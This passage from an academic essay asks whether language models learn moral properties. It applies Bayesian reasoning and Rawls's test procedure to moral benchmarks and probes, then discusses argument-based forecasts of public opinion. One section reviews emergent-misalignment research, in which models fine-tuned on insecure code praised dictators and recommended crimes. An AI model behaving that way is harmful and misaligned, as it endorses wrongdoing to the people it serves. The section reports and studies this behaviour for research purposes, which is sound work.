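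Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, also questions the comparison with the patients, arguing that the base-rate charge assumes random sampling from a population of theories, whereas scientists don't pick theories at random. According to Nyström, Boge and Dyck reply that even a selection process that favours true theories doesn't establish how probable any one of them was to begin with. Training isn't random sampling either, but it favours weights that match the labels, so it favours moral truth only to the extent that the labels reflect it.

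### Three hypotheses and a worked example

The comparison so far has been between a true theory and a false one. For a learned moral concept, it is between the property, judgment and artefact hypotheses. The numbers below are invented to represent the views of someone who thinks it unlikely, but possible, that a model has picked up a moral property.

| | Property hypothesis | Judgment hypothesis | Artefact hypothesis |
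| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance of success on held-out human judgments | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Prior × chance | 0.045 | 0.585 | 0.060 |
| Probability after that success | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

The three products add up to 0.69, and dividing each by this total gives the last row. The 0.2 chance under the artefact hypothesis assumes that the held-out cases differ enough from the training data for an accidental pattern to fail on most of them. If the held-out cases were instead a random fifth of the same data, the chance would be closer to 0.9.

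The probability of the artefact hypothesis has fallen from 0.30 to 0.09. The property hypothesis has become slightly more probable, but only because the artefact hypothesis has become less so. The judgment hypothesis is still 13 times as probable as the property hypothesis, as it was before the test, and repeating the test would not change that ratio. After a thousand successes of this kind, the probability of the artefact hypothesis would be close to zero, and that of the property hypothesis would have levelled off at 1 in 14, or about 0.07.

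Selection during training can explain a model's success on its training data without either hypothesis, but it can't explain success on new kinds of case. *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* defends explanation by selection with a story about a company that supplies psychics. A customer secretly picks a number between 000 and 999, and a psychic called Clara names it correctly. It then turns out that the company asked 100,000 people to guess and put forward one who was right. About 100 of them would be right by luck, so Clara's success is no sign of special powers. Leplin had objected that selection explains only why we end up with successful theories, just as strict entry rules explain why Wimbledon finalists are good players without explaining why these particular players are good. The customer can reply that he doesn't need an explanation of why Clara in particular was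 right. This reply works for the training data, because training keeps what fits. But if Clara then correctly named a second number, which had played no part in choosing her, the size of the original pool would not explain it. Success on new kinds of case is like naming the second number. The judgment hypothesis explains it well enough, since people's judgments follow patterns and a model that has learned them can apply them to new cases.

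### Predictions that separate property from judgment

The held-out result leaves the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged because both give it a probability of 0.9. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 1. A prediction can change the odds only if the two hypotheses give it different probabilities.

Suppose the researchers find such a prediction, with a probability of 0.8 under the property hypothesis, 0.2 under the judgment hypothesis and 0.05 under the artefact hypothesis (again, invented numbers). If it comes true, the probabilities of the three hypotheses move from 0.07, 0.85 and 0.09 to about 0.23, 0.75 and 0.02. The probability of the property hypothesis more than triples but remains below one half. A second, independent success of the same kind would raise it to about 0.55. If the first prediction had failed, the probability of the property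 hypothesis would have dropped to about 0.02.

The result still depends on the prior. A more sceptical person, who gives the property hypothesis a prior of 0.001 and moves the difference to the judgment hypothesis, ends at about 0.006 after the held-out success and one separating success. A more hopeful person, who starts at 0.20 and takes the difference from the judgment hypothesis, ends at about 0.61. But each separating success multiplies the odds by four, so five of them would bring even the sceptic past one half. Dawid and Hartmann wanted this sort of convergence, though here it comes from repeated tests of one concept rather than from a record of many theories. The successes must be independent, and five surveys that share a badly worded question are not. An error theorist whose prior is exactly zero will stay at zero after any number of successes.

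In *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, Frost-Arnold argues that scientists usually reject explanations that neither lead to new predictions nor unify facts that seemed unrelated, which is a reason to demand a prediction of this kind before accepting an explanation. The classic example is the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. The claim predicts only that opium will put people to sleep, which we already knew. Frost-Arnold's target is scientific realism, but his argument applies just as well to the idea that a model predicts our judgments because it has detected wrongness. If that idea predicts nothing beyond what the judgment hypothesis predicts, it has the same fault as the explanation of opium. Frost-Arnold notes that even Le Verrier's planet was accepted only after astronomers had seen it.

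To separate the two hypotheses, a prediction has to concern something people have got wrong, or at least something on which the model's output differs from people's judgments. Suppose 80 per cent of raters see nothing wrong with a care home that gives its residents sedatives at night without telling them. The model's training data contain nothing about sedatives, and its moral feature places the practice close to theft and deceit. On the judgment hypothesis, the model is most likely wrong, and raters who learn more will probably go on accepting the practice. On the property hypothesis, the model may have detected something the raters missed. If so, and if people judge better when they know more, raters who spend a day reading the residents' accounts should tend to change their minds.

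The property hypothesis doesn't by itself imply that anyone will change their mind, so the researchers have to add an assumption that links wrongness to something they can observe. Here the assumption is that better information leads people towards moral truth. Someone who rejects it has no reason to give the prediction a probability of 0.8, so the researchers should state the assumption and the probabilities before they collect any results.

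The figure of 0.2 under the judgment hypothesis can also be challenged. A language model has read many accounts of people changing their minds after hearing from those affected, so it may have learned how people judge when they are well informed as well as how they judge at first. If this raises the probability of a successful prediction under the judgment hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.7, a success raises the probability of the property hypothesis only from 0.065 to 0.08. This is the best defence of the judgment hypothesis, and a good test has to make it implausible, for example by using a model that has read little about how opinions shift.

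Physicists looking for the W particle faced a similar problem, because they needed to know how often other collisions would leave the same traces. Magnus and Callender point out that the physicists could work this out from theories they had tested separately. Researchers could estimate the equivalent rate for a model's moral predictions by measuring how often a control concept, such as etiquette, passes the same kind of test. They have no comparable way to measure the prior.

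### Does the separation make sense for an ideal-observer theorist?

The property and judgment hypotheses differ even for an ideal-observer theorist, who thinks moral truth depends on an ideal observer's judgment, as long as the judgment hypothesis is about the judgments people actually make. Actual people are often ignorant or have something to gain, so the two hypotheses give different predictions about the care home. The test is also more direct for this theorist, because a well-informed and disinterested rater roughly approximates the ideal observer. The theorist doesn't have to assume that information leads people to the truth, only that a day's reading brings raters closer to full information and impartiality.

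The separation disappears if we extend the judgment hypothesis to the judgments people would make under ideal conditions. For an ideal-observer theorist, a concept that tracks those judgments tracks moral truth, so no experiment could distinguish the two. Non-naturalists would still see a difference, because they think even ideal observers could be wrong. But the care-home experiment can't help decide whether ideal observers are wrong. Raters would be just as likely to change their minds as predicted whether the model had learned a moral fact that holds independently of all observers or had learned what informed people would think.

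Real observers may also disagree. Suppose Dutch and Japanese raters read the same accounts for the same length of time and reach opposite verdicts on the sedatives. The ideal-observer theorist could conclude that there are two moral truths, one for each group, or that one group hasn't yet reflected enough. Unless she said beforehand which conclusion she would draw, she can count the model as right whichever verdict it predicted.

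## Predicting moral judgments about cases the model has never seen

The most direct test of a learned moral concept is to give the model a case it has never seen and compare its judgment with people's. John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) proposed testing moral principles in much the same way, but under stricter conditions than the later tests of machines.

### Rawls's procedure

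Rawls, an American philosopher, first chooses whose judgments should count. A competent judge has ordinary intelligence, knows the relevant facts, listens to reasons, tries to allow for his own biases and can imagine other people's interests as if they were his own. He need not hold any particular moral opinion. If the definition required one, agreement with competent judges would not count in favor of a principle.

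A considered judgment is a moral judgment made calmly, with full information and no personal stake. Rawls's list of conditions is longer. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the verdict, have looked into the facts and heard all sides, and feel certain. Competent judges at other times and places must have decided similar cases the same way. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one. And the judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying a moral principle.

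This last condition prevents circularity. Judges who decide every case by asking what would maximise welfare will agree with the principle of maximising welfare, whatever its merits. This is the reverse of ordinary leakage, because the theory influences the answers used to test it.

Rawls gives four grounds for accepting a set of principles. The first is that the principles "explicate" the considered judgments, meaning that someone who applied them consistently would reach the same verdict in each case. The second is that competent judges come to accept them after open discussion. The third is that they settle existing disputes and difficult new cases in a way that nearly all the judges find reasonable, which he compares to a scientific theory's ability to foresee unknown facts. The fourth is that when a principle conflicts with a considered judgment, the judges sometimes decide that the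 judgment was mistaken.

A realist would call the first ground accommodation, and the third is the closest to novel prediction. But the judges in the third test know the principle and have discussed it, so persuasion may explain some of their agreement, whereas it could not have affected where Galle found Neptune. A trained model allows a cleaner test, because researchers can hide its verdicts until the judges have decided.

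The machine tests are much worse in another respect. Their raters are usually crowd workers who read a sentence or two about an invented situation and pick a label. They haven't heard all sides of the case, and often it has none. A model that matches these labels has predicted people's first reactions, which may differ from their considered judgments.

### Models trained on labelled verdicts

Delphi was the best-known attempt to train a model on moral verdicts at scale. Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, put it online in 2021 and published a journal article about it in 2025. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations merged from existing collections. Delphi could distinguish helping a friend from helping a friend spread fake news. In the first tests, people accepted a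 little over 90 per cent of its answers, compared with roughly half for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020 that was given no examples of the task. Current language models do far better than GPT-3 did.

Delphi's test items came from the same collections as its training items, so only the items themselves were new, which is the lowest step on the graded scale of novelty. Members of the public gave Delphi a harder test because they could type in anything. They soon found that adding a cheerful phrase could reverse a verdict. For example, Delphi approved of committing genocide if it made everybody happy. A model would make this mistake if it had learned that "makes everybody happy" usually goes with a good verdict, but not if it had learned why genocide is wrong.

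Critics also objected that the labels came largely from crowd workers in the United States. Zeerak Talat and colleagues argued in 2021 that averaging these workers' opinions shows what one group thinks, and that presenting the result as ethical judgment gives it unearned authority. The narrow pool also weakens the test, because the same kind of people labeled both the training and test cases.

ETHICS, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has five parts, on justice, duties, virtues, welfare and commonsense morality. Each part has an ordinary test set and a "hard" one, which the researchers built by using small models to filter out items that were easy to classify from superficial cues. On the commonsense part, one of the better models of the time scored about 90 per cent on the ordinary test and about 63 per cent on the hard one, where guessing would give about 50.

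This drop suggests that much of the ordinary score depended on accidental patterns, as the artefact hypothesis predicts. It probably overstates that dependence, because a filter that keeps items models get wrong also keeps items that people mislabelled. The hard items are no further from the training data than the ordinary ones in topic, raters or style, so they belong on the same low step of the scale, although they are much better at exposing a model that has learned a shortcut. Repeating the test on a current model would show less, because the items and answers have been online for years.

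In work published in 2022, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues used almost no labels. They put verbs into questions such as "Should I … ?" and had a language model turn each question into a list of numbers. They treated each list as a point in space and calculated the direction along which the points were most spread out. Things people should do lay towards one end and things they shouldn't towards the other, and positions along this "moral direction" agreed well with ratings from a survey. The direction also separated some phrases that share a verb, such as "killing people" and "killing time".

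The survey was use-novel with respect to labels, unlike Delphi's tests, because no moral ratings were used to find the direction. But the underlying model was trained on text full of moral opinion, and the researchers chose the verbs. A list that runs from loving to murdering also runs from pleasant to unpleasant, so the direction may track pleasantness. Testing this would require many examples of unpleasant duties and pleasant wrongs.

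MoralExceptQA comes closer to Rawls's difficult cases. Zhijing Jin and colleagues built it in 2022 from 148 short stories about breaking a familiar rule, such as the rule against cutting in line, and recorded how many people found each breach acceptable. A model that knows only that cutting in line is rude will misjudge the person who has an emergency or wants to ask a quick question. Jin and colleagues did not train a model on the stories. They had an existing model answer a series of questions about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose, and it scored about six points higher than the best of seven other models. These tests partly qualify for the third step of the scale, the new kind of case, because an exception can require the opposite verdict from the rule. They qualify only partly because people have written a great deal about queues and who may jump them.

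### Whether moral probes survive a change of topic or wording

A model can answer correctly for many reasons, so several recent studies examined probes, which read a feature directly from a network's activations. A probe that has found a moral feature should still work when the topic or phrasing changes.

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained a separate probe on each of the five parts of ETHICS and tested each probe on the other four. In Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B, the virtue probe reached 95 per cent accuracy on its own part and the welfare probe reached 84 per cent. The duties probe got 67 per cent of the virtue items right, while the commonsense morality probe got 51 per cent of the justice items right, no better than chance.

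The probes also failed a much easier test. When Xu and colleagues reworded the scenarios without changing their meaning, a probe's outputs for the old and new versions bore little relation to each other. This is worse than failing on a new group of raters or a new topic, because different raters may legitimately give different answers, but rewording a scenario should not change the answer. Pushing the network's activations along the probes' directions changed whether it preferred the option labelled A or the one labelled B, but did not improve its moral answers. To their credit, the researchers ran these checks after submitting the paper and reported them in it, although the results undermine the claim that the probes had found ethical content.

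In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) studied a narrower distinction, between moral questions that appeal to a rule and those that appeal to an act's outcomes. Shi took scenarios from ETHICS and two similar collections, used fixed templates to put each into both forms, and trained a probe to tell the forms apart. For the harder test, Shi wrote 32 items in new phrasings, half of them about law. The table compares the probe with three methods that use only the words.

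| Method | Right on benchmark items | Right on the 32 new phrasings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the network's activations | 100% | 59% |
| Counts of single words | 100% | 50% |
| Counts of word pairs | 100% | 44% |
| Hand-written list of keywords | 88% | 75% |

The perfect benchmark scores mean very little, since a program that counts words did equally well. On the new phrasings the probe got 19 of 32 right, and random guessing would do at least that well almost one time in five. The probe also didn't beat the relevant baseline, a keyword list that a person could write in an afternoon.

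Shi also left out one source of scenarios at a time during training and tested the probe on that source. It scored 100, 90 and 100 per cent on three of them and 52 per cent on the fourth, the duties part of ETHICS, where both forms of the question began with nearly the same words. Shi gives the average as 97 per cent without the fourth source, but with it the average is 85 per cent. This suggests that the probe worked on new topics as long as the template still revealed the answer. Pushing activations along the probe's direction raised the network's share of correct verdicts from 61.3 to 65.0 per cent, so the network uses something along this direction, but the probe detects it poorly in unfamiliar wording.

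These tests reach only the second step of the scale, new wording, or the lower part of the third. The probes did so badly there that we should be cautious about claims of success on anything higher.

### Changes of language and of model

A natural next test is to translate the cases, since a moral concept should not depend on English phrasing. The results are mixed, and they are hard to interpret because speakers of different languages may have different moral opinions.

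*MET* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on moral reasoning in one language and testing it in six. Training in Korean raised the model's Hindi score by 2.1 points, and training in Hindi raised its Korean score by the same amount. Both languages normally put the verb last. Training transferred much less between Chinese and Korean, whose cultures share a Confucian heritage, with a gain of 0.8 points in one direction and a loss of 0.4 in the other. One might expect a learned moral outlook to transfer best between similar cultures, so the gains seem to come partly from skill with a type of sentence. The differences are small, though, and come from one model.

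Language also affects a single model's apparent values. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models answered a psychological questionnaire about moral values in six languages. They gave fairly high importance to caring for others in most languages, but their scores for loyalty, authority and purity varied a good deal. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) separates the language of a question from the language the model reasons in, and describes cases where changing only the reasoning language reversed the verdict. Poor translation is an unlikely cause, because the measured translation bias was far smaller than the effect.

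The artefact hypothesis predicts this instability. The judgment hypothesis can also accommodate it, because a model that has learned how people judge may have learned that Russian and English writers judge differently. The property hypothesis is harder to reconcile with it, because whether an act is wrong may depend on local circumstances but doesn't depend on the language someone uses to think about it.

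Researchers have also moved probes from one network to another. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained to read ethical frameworks from a Llama model and tested on a Qwen model, or the reverse, did 32.5 to 47.6 per cent worse than probes trained on the model being tested. The transferred probes predicted no better than guesses based only on how common each framework was. This is weaker evidence against a shared concept than it looks, because two networks trained separately have no reason to store the same information along the same axes. A fair test would first have to match up the axes.

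### Moral judgment compared with manners, prudence and taste

Even a probe that works across every change of wording and language might be detecting something broader than morality. Testing a control concept, such as etiquette, can reveal this. If the network uses the same parts to process rudeness and theft, its success on moral cases is no sign that it is sensitive to moral facts in particular.

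Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, ran the most careful test of this kind. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ morally but only by a word or two, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Other pairs differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and others described good and bad things that involve nobody's conduct. Five people who did not know the study's purpose rated the pairs, and 227 of 242 passed. The researchers fixed their hypotheses before running any model on the new pairs.

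In each of 14 models, the researchers had already found the ten attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier words to later ones, that most affected the answer to moral prompts. They measured a head's effect by running the model on the worse phrase while copying in that head's output from the better one, and recording how far the verdict moved. They then compared the ten heads' share of the total effect on moral pairs with their share on the other normative pairs. The ratio was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. So the heads that researchers might have called moral account for about the same share of the effect when the model judges a rude guest or an unchecked tent.

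Some sets of internal features did worse. In one model, 91 features had seemed to distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones, with an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. When Liga and colleagues changed the last word of the neutral prompts to "morally", the average for those prompts rose to 0.096. When they changed the last word of the moral prompts to "typically", the average for those prompts fell to 0.007, so the features had mostly been responding to the word "morally".

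The models contain some information about which standard applies. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they favoured the raters' answer 81 to 92 per cent of the time. Removing the direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested.

The same study includes an out-of-distribution success. The researchers found the ten heads using short phrases that ended in "is morally", then removed them while the models processed 400 ETHICS scenarios written by other people. This reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent when they removed ten random heads. The result reaches about the third step of the scale, but the prediction is about which parts of the network matter, and the network's moral verdicts may still be wrong.

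Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found more that seems specific to morality. Six probes, each trained to separate sentences about one type of moral concern from matched neutral sentences, pointed in partly similar directions. Their average cosine, a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for probes for a matched set of non-moral concepts. But these probes need not distinguish a sentence about cruelty from one about kindness, since both are moral text. Reblitz-Richardson also raises the possibility that the shared component is emotional intensity.

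Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concerns into those that protect individuals, such as care and fairness, and those that bind groups, such as loyalty and authority. It predicts that the six directions should fall into these two groups, but they did not. This failure means little, because six concerns can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have happened by chance one time in ten. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that similar directions appear before preference training and are arranged in a way that agrees with human moral perception. We should expect this from a network that learned from what people write about morality.

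### Insecure code and broadly harmful answers

Jan Betley and colleagues found a surprising generalisation in 2025 when they took a language model that normally behaved well and trained it further on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. This behaviour, called emergent misalignment, appeared in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

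Someone who thought the network had a general concept of bad conduct might have predicted this. If different kinds of wrongdoing are connected inside the network, training that increases one kind should increase the others. Later researchers therefore looked for such a connection.

Nadaf studied a model that had not yet received harmful training. The model read the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations showed how the model represents the two kinds of speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, these differences lay in overlapping parts of the activation space. When Nadaf blocked this shared part during harmful training, the rate of broadly harmful answers fell from 27.7 per cent to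 zero, while blocking a random part of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared part to the untouched model produced harmful answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the result doesn't show that the broad effect can be separated from the narrow one.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a smaller model, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far the head pushed the network towards harmful answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Restoring the original output of each copy's top five heads cut harmful answers from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent for the medical copy, from 50.7 to 12.5 for the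 financial one and from 41.7 to 11.1 for the sports one. The final test used only nine questions, and the researchers found the heads using only answers from the medical copy, which may have made the three copies look more alike.

Some of this work makes predictions in the strict sense. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on a test question before harmful training could predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in an artificial set of tasks, harmful behaviour spread further from tasks the model had learned well.

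Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. In Nadaf's own experiments, human-readable answers did not show the difference between insecure code and the same code for teaching. The teaching versions led to a slightly higher rate of harmful answers, 4.5 to 8.0 per cent against 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for the insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a misaligned model that a few good examples seemed to realign almost at once, but the speed came largely from a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could again push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates of harmful answers can differ greatly in which harmful things they do, so a single rate is a poor measure of a general concept of badness.

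In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a network on insecure code also changes what it says about politics and crime. Generalization that broad would rank high on the scale if the outcome were a moral judgment. But the outcome is the network's behavior after training, so it can test a theory of networks. Nobody disputes that recommending crimes is bad, and the experiments don't help settle any other moral question.

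The connection between kinds of bad conduct also has an ordinary explanation. In the text that models learn from, people who are reckless or malicious in one matter are often so in others, and a network that predicts text well will learn this. Characteristics with no moral content show the same pattern. Nadaf looked for a shared representation of writing style and found that it overlapped across subjects even more than the reckless-speaker representation did (0.80 against 0.51, where 1 is complete overlap). A formal writer tends to be formal about everything, and a network can learn that even if formality is not a deep fact about the world.

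### When the model departs from its annotators

The benchmarks described here count every disagreement with a label as a mistake, so a model whose moral verdicts were better than its annotators' would score lower than one that copied the annotators exactly. A discovery would therefore first appear as an error, but most apparent errors are real ones, including Delphi's verdict on genocide.

A model's confidence doesn't help tell the two apart. When Xu and colleagues moved probes between parts of ETHICS, accuracy collapsed but confidence stayed high, exceeding accuracy by more than 0.4. A probe can have more than 90 per cent confidence in its answers when only half of them are right.

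Some disagreements between a model and its raters only correct careless labelling. If raters press the wrong button for one item in twenty, a model that has learned the general pattern will give the right answer on those items, as models trained by fallible supervisors sometimes do. The raters would accept the correction as soon as they reread the item, so they learn nothing new about morality from it.

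A disagreement with the raters is more interesting when they share a verdict and would repeat it. Rawls designed his fourth test for this situation. In his example, people often blame someone for a characteristic that the person could not have changed by choosing to. When someone points out that this conflicts with the rule against condemning people for such characteristics, many withdraw the blame and keep the rule. Rawls adds that finding the cause of the original mistake, such as a false belief or a narrow bias, is desirable but not essential.

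Suppose raters condemn a man who stood silent on a bridge while a child fell into the canal below, but a model trained on their other verdicts classifies his conduct as acceptable. The description mentions that he had lost his voice after an operation. Researchers can first retell the story in several ways to rule out an accident of wording, then change one fact at a time. If the model classifies the conduct as unacceptable when the man could have shouted but kept filming, and as acceptable when his legs were trapped, its verdicts depend on whether the person could have acted otherwise. If its verdict flips when the canal becomes a river, the model has made an error and the researchers need not test further.

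The next step is to find a rule that covers many such disagreements and state it in plain words. Rawls requires principles that an ordinary competent person can apply, but a network gives only verdicts, so the raters have no principle to weigh. Researchers have to infer the rule from the pattern of verdicts or from the network's internal workings. The features that turned out to follow the word "morally" show that the second method is risky. Researchers should therefore work out what a proposed rule implies about further cases, and check those verdicts before they tell anyone the rule.

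Finally, competent judges who have not seen the model's verdicts should consider the rule alongside the cases it contradicts, with enough time, the full facts and a chance to hear objections. A second group should consider an equally well-argued rival rule, because a fluent argument can win agreement for a bad principle. The model's departure passes Rawls's test if judges in the first group give up their verdict on the silent man far more often than those in the second, and can say what misled them, perhaps that they had overlooked the detail about his voice.

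This would be a discovery about the raters, whose verdict conflicted with something they accepted on reflection. It would be weaker evidence of a discovery about morality, because the idea that we shouldn't blame people for what they couldn't help is ancient and appears throughout the text that language models learn from. As with the care home, the model may only have learned what people accept when they think harder. For stronger evidence, a model's departures would have to point to a principle that nobody had written down, and judges would have to accept it for reasons they could defend without mentioning the model. None of the tests described here has produced such a principle.

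## Forecasting moral opinion from the arguments behind it

A moral concept that a model learned from one period's judgments might also predict how those judgments will change. Such a prediction would be more novel than a verdict on an unfamiliar case, because nobody has the answers yet. Researchers in Sweden have published forecasts of this kind without training a model, using a short survey about the arguments on each side of a question and two numbers estimated from old polls. A learned concept would deserve special credit for its forecasts only if they beat these simple ones.

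### Why some opinions gain ground

Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed moral argument theory in 2015 to explain why American opinion has moved in a liberal direction on many moral questions. It builds on Moral Foundations Theory and separates arguments about harm, fairness and liberty from arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. In surveys, conservatives say that all of these matter to their moral judgments, while liberals mostly care about the first three.

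Eriksson and Strimling add that people hear moral arguments in daily life, largely agree on which arguments can support which opinion, and are more likely to change their minds when they hear an argument of a kind they accept. Suppose people usually defend one side of a question with fairness arguments, which can persuade anyone, and the other with purity arguments, which can persuade only conservatives. The fairness side will slowly gain, even if most arguments persuade nobody.

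Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, put this into equations. People meet at random and sometimes hear an argument for the opinion they don't hold. Conservatives are equally likely to switch in either direction. Liberals are less likely to switch away from the opinion with the better harm, fairness and liberty arguments than towards it. Let l and c be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold that opinion, p its share in the whole population, q the proportion of liberals, and a the size of the advantage, from 0 to 1. With k for the chance that someone hears an argument and finds it persuasive, the equations simplify to:

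change in l = k × [a × l × (1 − p) − (1 − q) × (l − c)]

change in c = k × q × (l − c)

Suppose both groups start at 50 per cent, two thirds of people are liberals, a is 0.4 and k is 0.1. In the first step liberals rise to 51 per cent and conservatives stay at 50. In the second step conservatives gain a little under a tenth of a point, because they now meet slightly more people on the favoured side. In this model conservatives move only because liberals have moved first.

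### Measuring argument advantage

Argument advantage is the extent to which arguments about harm, fairness and liberty fit one opinion better than its opposite. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, measured it for 98 questions from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. They recruited 568 Americans online, and about 110 of them rated each question. Raters first gave their own answer, for example on whether they favoured the death penalty for murder. They then ticked the arguments that supported their answer on a list with one argument of each kind. Finally, they ticked the arguments they would expect from someone who had given the opposite answer.

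Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, count four kinds of argument: fairness, liberty, violence and other harm. For example, if a rater ticks fairness and harm for "yes" and liberty for "no", "yes" scores 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The argument advantage is the average score over all raters. It can range from −1 to 1, but for 27 questions from an American election survey it ranged only from −0.24 to 0.28.

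Raters can agree about the arguments while disagreeing about the question. Vartanova and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 means that two groups gave identical scores. Liberals and conservatives reached 0.93, compared with about 0.94 expected for two random halves of the same sample. Agreement between people on opposite sides of a question was lower, at 0.82 in the United States and 0.53 in Brazil, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 expected if the groups differed only by chance. Vartanova and colleagues conclude that the link between opinions and arguments is partly objective, by which they mean that the scores depend little on who does the rating. Objectivity in this sense doesn't show whether any of the opinions is right.

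### From a score to a forecast

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, used these scores to make dated forecasts. They measured an opinion's popularity, y, by its logit, ln(y ÷ (1 − y)), which keeps forecasts between 0 and 100 per cent. A rise of 0.05 in the logit adds about 1.2 points to an opinion that half the population holds, but only about 0.2 points to one that 95 per cent hold.

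They assume that each opinion's logit changes at a steady rate, the drift, apart from random noise. The drift depends on argument advantage:

drift = α + β × argument advantage

α and β come from a straight line fitted through the past drifts and scores of all the opinions, with each drift estimated from earlier surveys. For forecasts from 2018, α is 0.00 and β is 0.24.

The formula is given without a unit of time, but past trends suggest that the unit is almost certainly a year. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) lists the survey's figures for the share of people who say that same-sex relations are not wrong, which rose from 13 per cent in 1990 to 57 per cent in 2018. The logit rose from −1.90 to 0.28, or 0.078 a year. If β applies to a year, an argument advantage of about 0.32 would produce this trend, which is just above the range in the election survey.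 If β applied to the two years between surveys, the advantage would have to be 0.65, and if it applied to a decade, more than 3, which is outside the range of the scale.

For example, an opinion that 60 per cent of people held in 2018 might have an argument advantage of 0.20, which is an invented figure. Its logit is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.405, and its drift is 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.048 a year. The forecast logit for 2021 is 0.405 + 0.144 = 0.549, which converts back to 63.4 per cent. The forecast for 2030 is 72.7 per cent.

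Strimling and colleagues compare this method with a baseline that predicts no change and with a method that continues each opinion's past trend. They measure error by the mean squared deviation, the average of the squared differences, in percentage points, between forecast and survey. A forecast that misses every opinion by 5 points scores 25.

| Forecast from | Survey year | Opinions | Argument advantage | Past trend | No change |
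| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 2018 | 63 | 19.9 | 27.8 | 44.9 |
| 2012 | 2018 | 63 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 44.7 |
| 2014 | 2018 | 63 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| 2016 | 2018 | 63 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| 2018 | 2021 | 60 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 32.7 |
| 2018 | 2021, without 14 opinions | 46 | 15.7 | 18.3 | 21.3 |

### The backtest

The first four rows are a backtest, in which the researchers made forecasts from an earlier year using only the polls up to then. For forecasts from 2010, the argument method had a typical error of about 4.5 points, compared with 6.7 for assuming no change and 5.3 for extending past trends. Its lead over past trends disappears in two-year forecasts. Opinion moves little in that time, and sampling error in the polls hides much of the difference.

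The backtest excludes polls taken after its pretended date, but it doesn't apply that cutoff to the argument scores. Vartanova and colleagues don't say when they collected their ratings, but their list of arguments extends one that the group published in 2019, so the ratings probably date from long after 2010. By then much of the change in the backtest had already happened, and raters had heard years of debate about same-sex marriage and marijuana. If the arguments of a winning side become more familiar, raters will tick more of them than they would have in 2010, and the forecast will use information about the outcome it is supposed to predict.

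In their 2025 paper, Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested directly whether argument advantage stays the same over time. They infer that it does because opinion trends are steady, but other steady causes, such as rising education or falling church attendance, could also produce such trends. Older and younger raters give nearly the same scores, which suggests that the scores depend little on the rater's age. It doesn't show that raters in an earlier period would have given the same scores, because both groups had lived through the same debates. The theory was also devised to explain a liberal trend that was already known, so the backtest is partly accommodation, even though no one used the 2018 polls to set α and β.

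The argument method may also predict better than extrapolating past trends for a reason unrelated to arguments. Extrapolation estimates a separate drift for each of 63 opinions, each from a few noisy polls, while the argument method estimates two numbers from all the opinions together. Extrapolation is therefore more flexible and more likely to fit noise, like the cubic curve that passed through every measurement.

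### The forecast for 2021

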